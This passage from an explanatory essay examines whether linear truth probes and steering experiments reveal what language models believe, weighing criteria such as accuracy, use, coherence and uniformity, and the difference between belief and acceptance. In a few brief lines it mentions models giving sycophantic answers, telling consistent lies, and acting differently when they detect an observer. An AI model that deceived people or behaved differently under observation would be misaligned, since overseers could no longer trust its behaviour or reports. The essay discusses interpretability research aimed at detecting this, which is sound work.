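| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
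|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

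The three kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the mass-mean direction had much larger effects. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction a probe has found.

A large effect doesn't show that the direction represents truth, either. The mass-mean direction from likely and unlikely text was fitted without any factual statements, yet its effect on false statements was 0.70 in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true statements about Spanish words tend to be probable (a correlation of 0.95). Negated statements about the same words would make a better test. For those, the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89, so a direction that only makes text seem likelier should push the model the wrong way.

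Subtracting the logistic direction made the 70-billion-parameter model reject true statements as confidently as it normally rejects false ones. The altered state had the wrong value and the model answered accordingly. Harding's third condition requires that such errors be possible. But the researchers caused this one, so the experiment doesn't show that the same state is also wrong when the model makes a mistake of its own.

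Ying and colleagues looked at the effect on factual questions instead of true-or-false verdicts. They gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters 1,024 questions, each with the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a truth direction at one layer. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the direction shared by all domains lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. They multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93.

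Almost nothing changed on questions where the model initially preferred the wrong answer. The effects were largest where it was already most confident in the right answer, about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. The specific directions therefore mainly strengthened correct answers and did not correct mistakes.

Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure of the general direction. It may mix factual truth with sycophancy, since a direction fitted to sycophantic answers did even more harm. Or it may be a sum of domain-specific directions that works well for a probe, although only the separate parts influence the model's answers. In the second case, the general direction would meet the uniformity criterion but not the use criterion, and the reverse would be true of the domain-specific directions, so no direction in this experiment would be a good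 candidate for belief by all four criteria. But the experiment covered only one model and one set of questions, so it can't establish that no such direction exists.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) comes closer to testing, on a model's own errors, whether the model uses what a probe reads. Its probes, trained to detect factual correctness, could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones as the model was giving them. They were much better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer. Steering the activations towards "correct" made the model less likely to retract.

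These probes did not track the facts, but they did track something that affects what the model does about its mistakes, as a belief would. This is more direct evidence that probes read beliefs than an accuracy score could be, and it fits Lu's finding that probes follow a model's self-judgement. What they track could still be closer to confidence or commitment, because a speaker may stand by an answer without being sure it is true.

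### Applying all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria together. They fitted linear probes to whole-layer activations and also to single attention heads, the parallel units that make up a model's attention component. They reported these results:

- **Accuracy:** large models were strongly sensitive to truth.
- **Use:** steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour.
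- **Coherence:** this was moderate across models.
- **Uniformity:** training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains.

The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing attitudes such as belief to language models, at least on some standard philosophical accounts.

Meeting several criteria is better evidence that a probe reads belief than high accuracy alone. A probe that only combines clues the model never uses, for example, should fail a test of whether the model uses what the probe detects. But the criterion of sensitivity to truth measures agreement with the facts, and in their abstract Mendozza and Søgaard report no separate result for statements that the models get wrong. Without that result, high accuracy is consistent with a probe that reads either what is true or what the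 model believes. Effective steering shows that the models respond to a direction, but not that the direction's value without steering reflects their mistakes.

Researchers could test this on a model that mistakenly believes cakes bake at 450°F. They would check that an existing probe scores the claim as true, push the model's activations along the probe's direction towards "false", and ask the model to program an oven for a cake. If the probe reads the belief behind the model's behaviour, the model should stop choosing 450. Repeating the test with an equally large push along a direction that separates likely from unlikely text would show whether the change is specific to truth.

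### Does behaviour have to come first?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that researchers can identify beliefs by looking for internal states that meet a list of criteria. One worry is that probes find the concepts researchers look for. For example, in a model trained on the board game Othello, searching for black and white squares gave very different results from searching for the current player's squares and the opponent's.

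Their main objection is that such tests can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while privately doubting it. Acceptance can influence output, apply across subjects and be fairly coherent, so a state could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, since belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

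Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying a model's behaviour in many settings, varying its training, standing instructions, prompts, tools, and how much of the conversation it can see. They compare this to neuroscience research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had studied these fish using signals that covered the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed that prey produce much narrower signals, and testing the fish with those signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

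The objection is convincing against a probe tested only on isolated sentences, but it less clearly counts against probing itself. Researchers could hold the evidence for a claim fixed, make acting on it wrongly more harmful, and see whether the probe's score changes. If it does, the probe may be reading acceptance. Some experiments already combine behaviour and probes, including those in which Kumar and colleagues trained models on four accounts of why people use AI. Friedman and Duede don't oppose this kind of work. They think interpretability can produce important results but should not be the largest part of the investigation.

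Some accounts define belief by behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) treats a model as believing a claim if it consistently asserts that claim, or text that agrees with it, when asked directly. This is easy to measure, but a model that told the same lie every time would count as believing it.

On the interpretationist view, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) discusses, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions as a whole well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. A consistent liar can then believe the truth, provided that its other actions show that it does. On this view, a probe reads belief if its scores help predict what the model will do. The most informative cases are again those where acting on the belief and acting on the facts would lead to different choices.

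Herrmann and Levinstein agree that beliefs should guide action, but doubt that behaviour is enough to identify a language model's beliefs. A researcher can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one will earn them a dollar if it is true. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can inspect every activation in a model, change it precisely and restart the model from the same state, which they can't do with a person.

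Part of this argument has weakened since 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein could describe models as doing little except producing text. Friedman and Duede point out that models now search the web, write code and send emails, so there is much more behaviour to study. But behaviour is least reliable when a model has a reason to mislead, and Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may act differently when they detect an observer. An internal measure would be most valuable in those cases, though researchers would still have to validate it in cases where they can trust the behaviour.

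### One belief or many?

All of this assumes that the model has a belief to find. A person's beliefs may be fragmented, with different situations bringing out conflicting ones, and Friedman and Duede argue that probes would struggle to detect this in a model. The experiments with personas and long conversations suggest that the problem is real. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, probe readings taken while a model was answering could also contradict the same model's reply to a separate verification question.

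Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria that apply to a model at one moment. They suggest that some beliefs should perhaps remain stable within a conversation, but leave open whether to require this. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that reliable use requires stable beliefs, because a correct answer isn't enough if the belief behind it gives way when the context changes.

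If beliefs vary in this way, a claim like "the model believes that Sydney is the capital" needs to specify a context, and researchers would have to establish the model's belief in the same context where they apply the probe. Canberra is the capital in every context, so a probe whose score changes with the conversation isn't simply following the facts.

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a research programme that could accommodate such changes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he sets the goal of "thought logging", a system that would list as many as possible of an AI's attitudes towards propositions over time. These attitudes include beliefs and desires, and Chalmers is open to including other kinds. The system would work from a description of the AI's computations, perhaps along with facts about its environment. More advanced versions could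 also record the AI's reasons for an attitude or the mechanism behind it.

A log of this kind wouldn't need to assume one permanent set of beliefs. It could record that a model believed a claim at the start of a conversation and merely accepted it later. Current truth probes only produce one score for a statement that a researcher has chosen, and the score doesn't show whether the model believes the statement, accepts it or is representing someone else's view.

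Chalmers calls thought logging a highly nontrivial goal and notes that even for humans it exists only in a limited, piecemeal form, based largely on behaviour. Although an AI's computations are much easier to record than a person's brain activity, researchers would still need cases where they already knew the AI's attitudes to check the log. A thought logger would therefore have the same validation problem as a truth probe.
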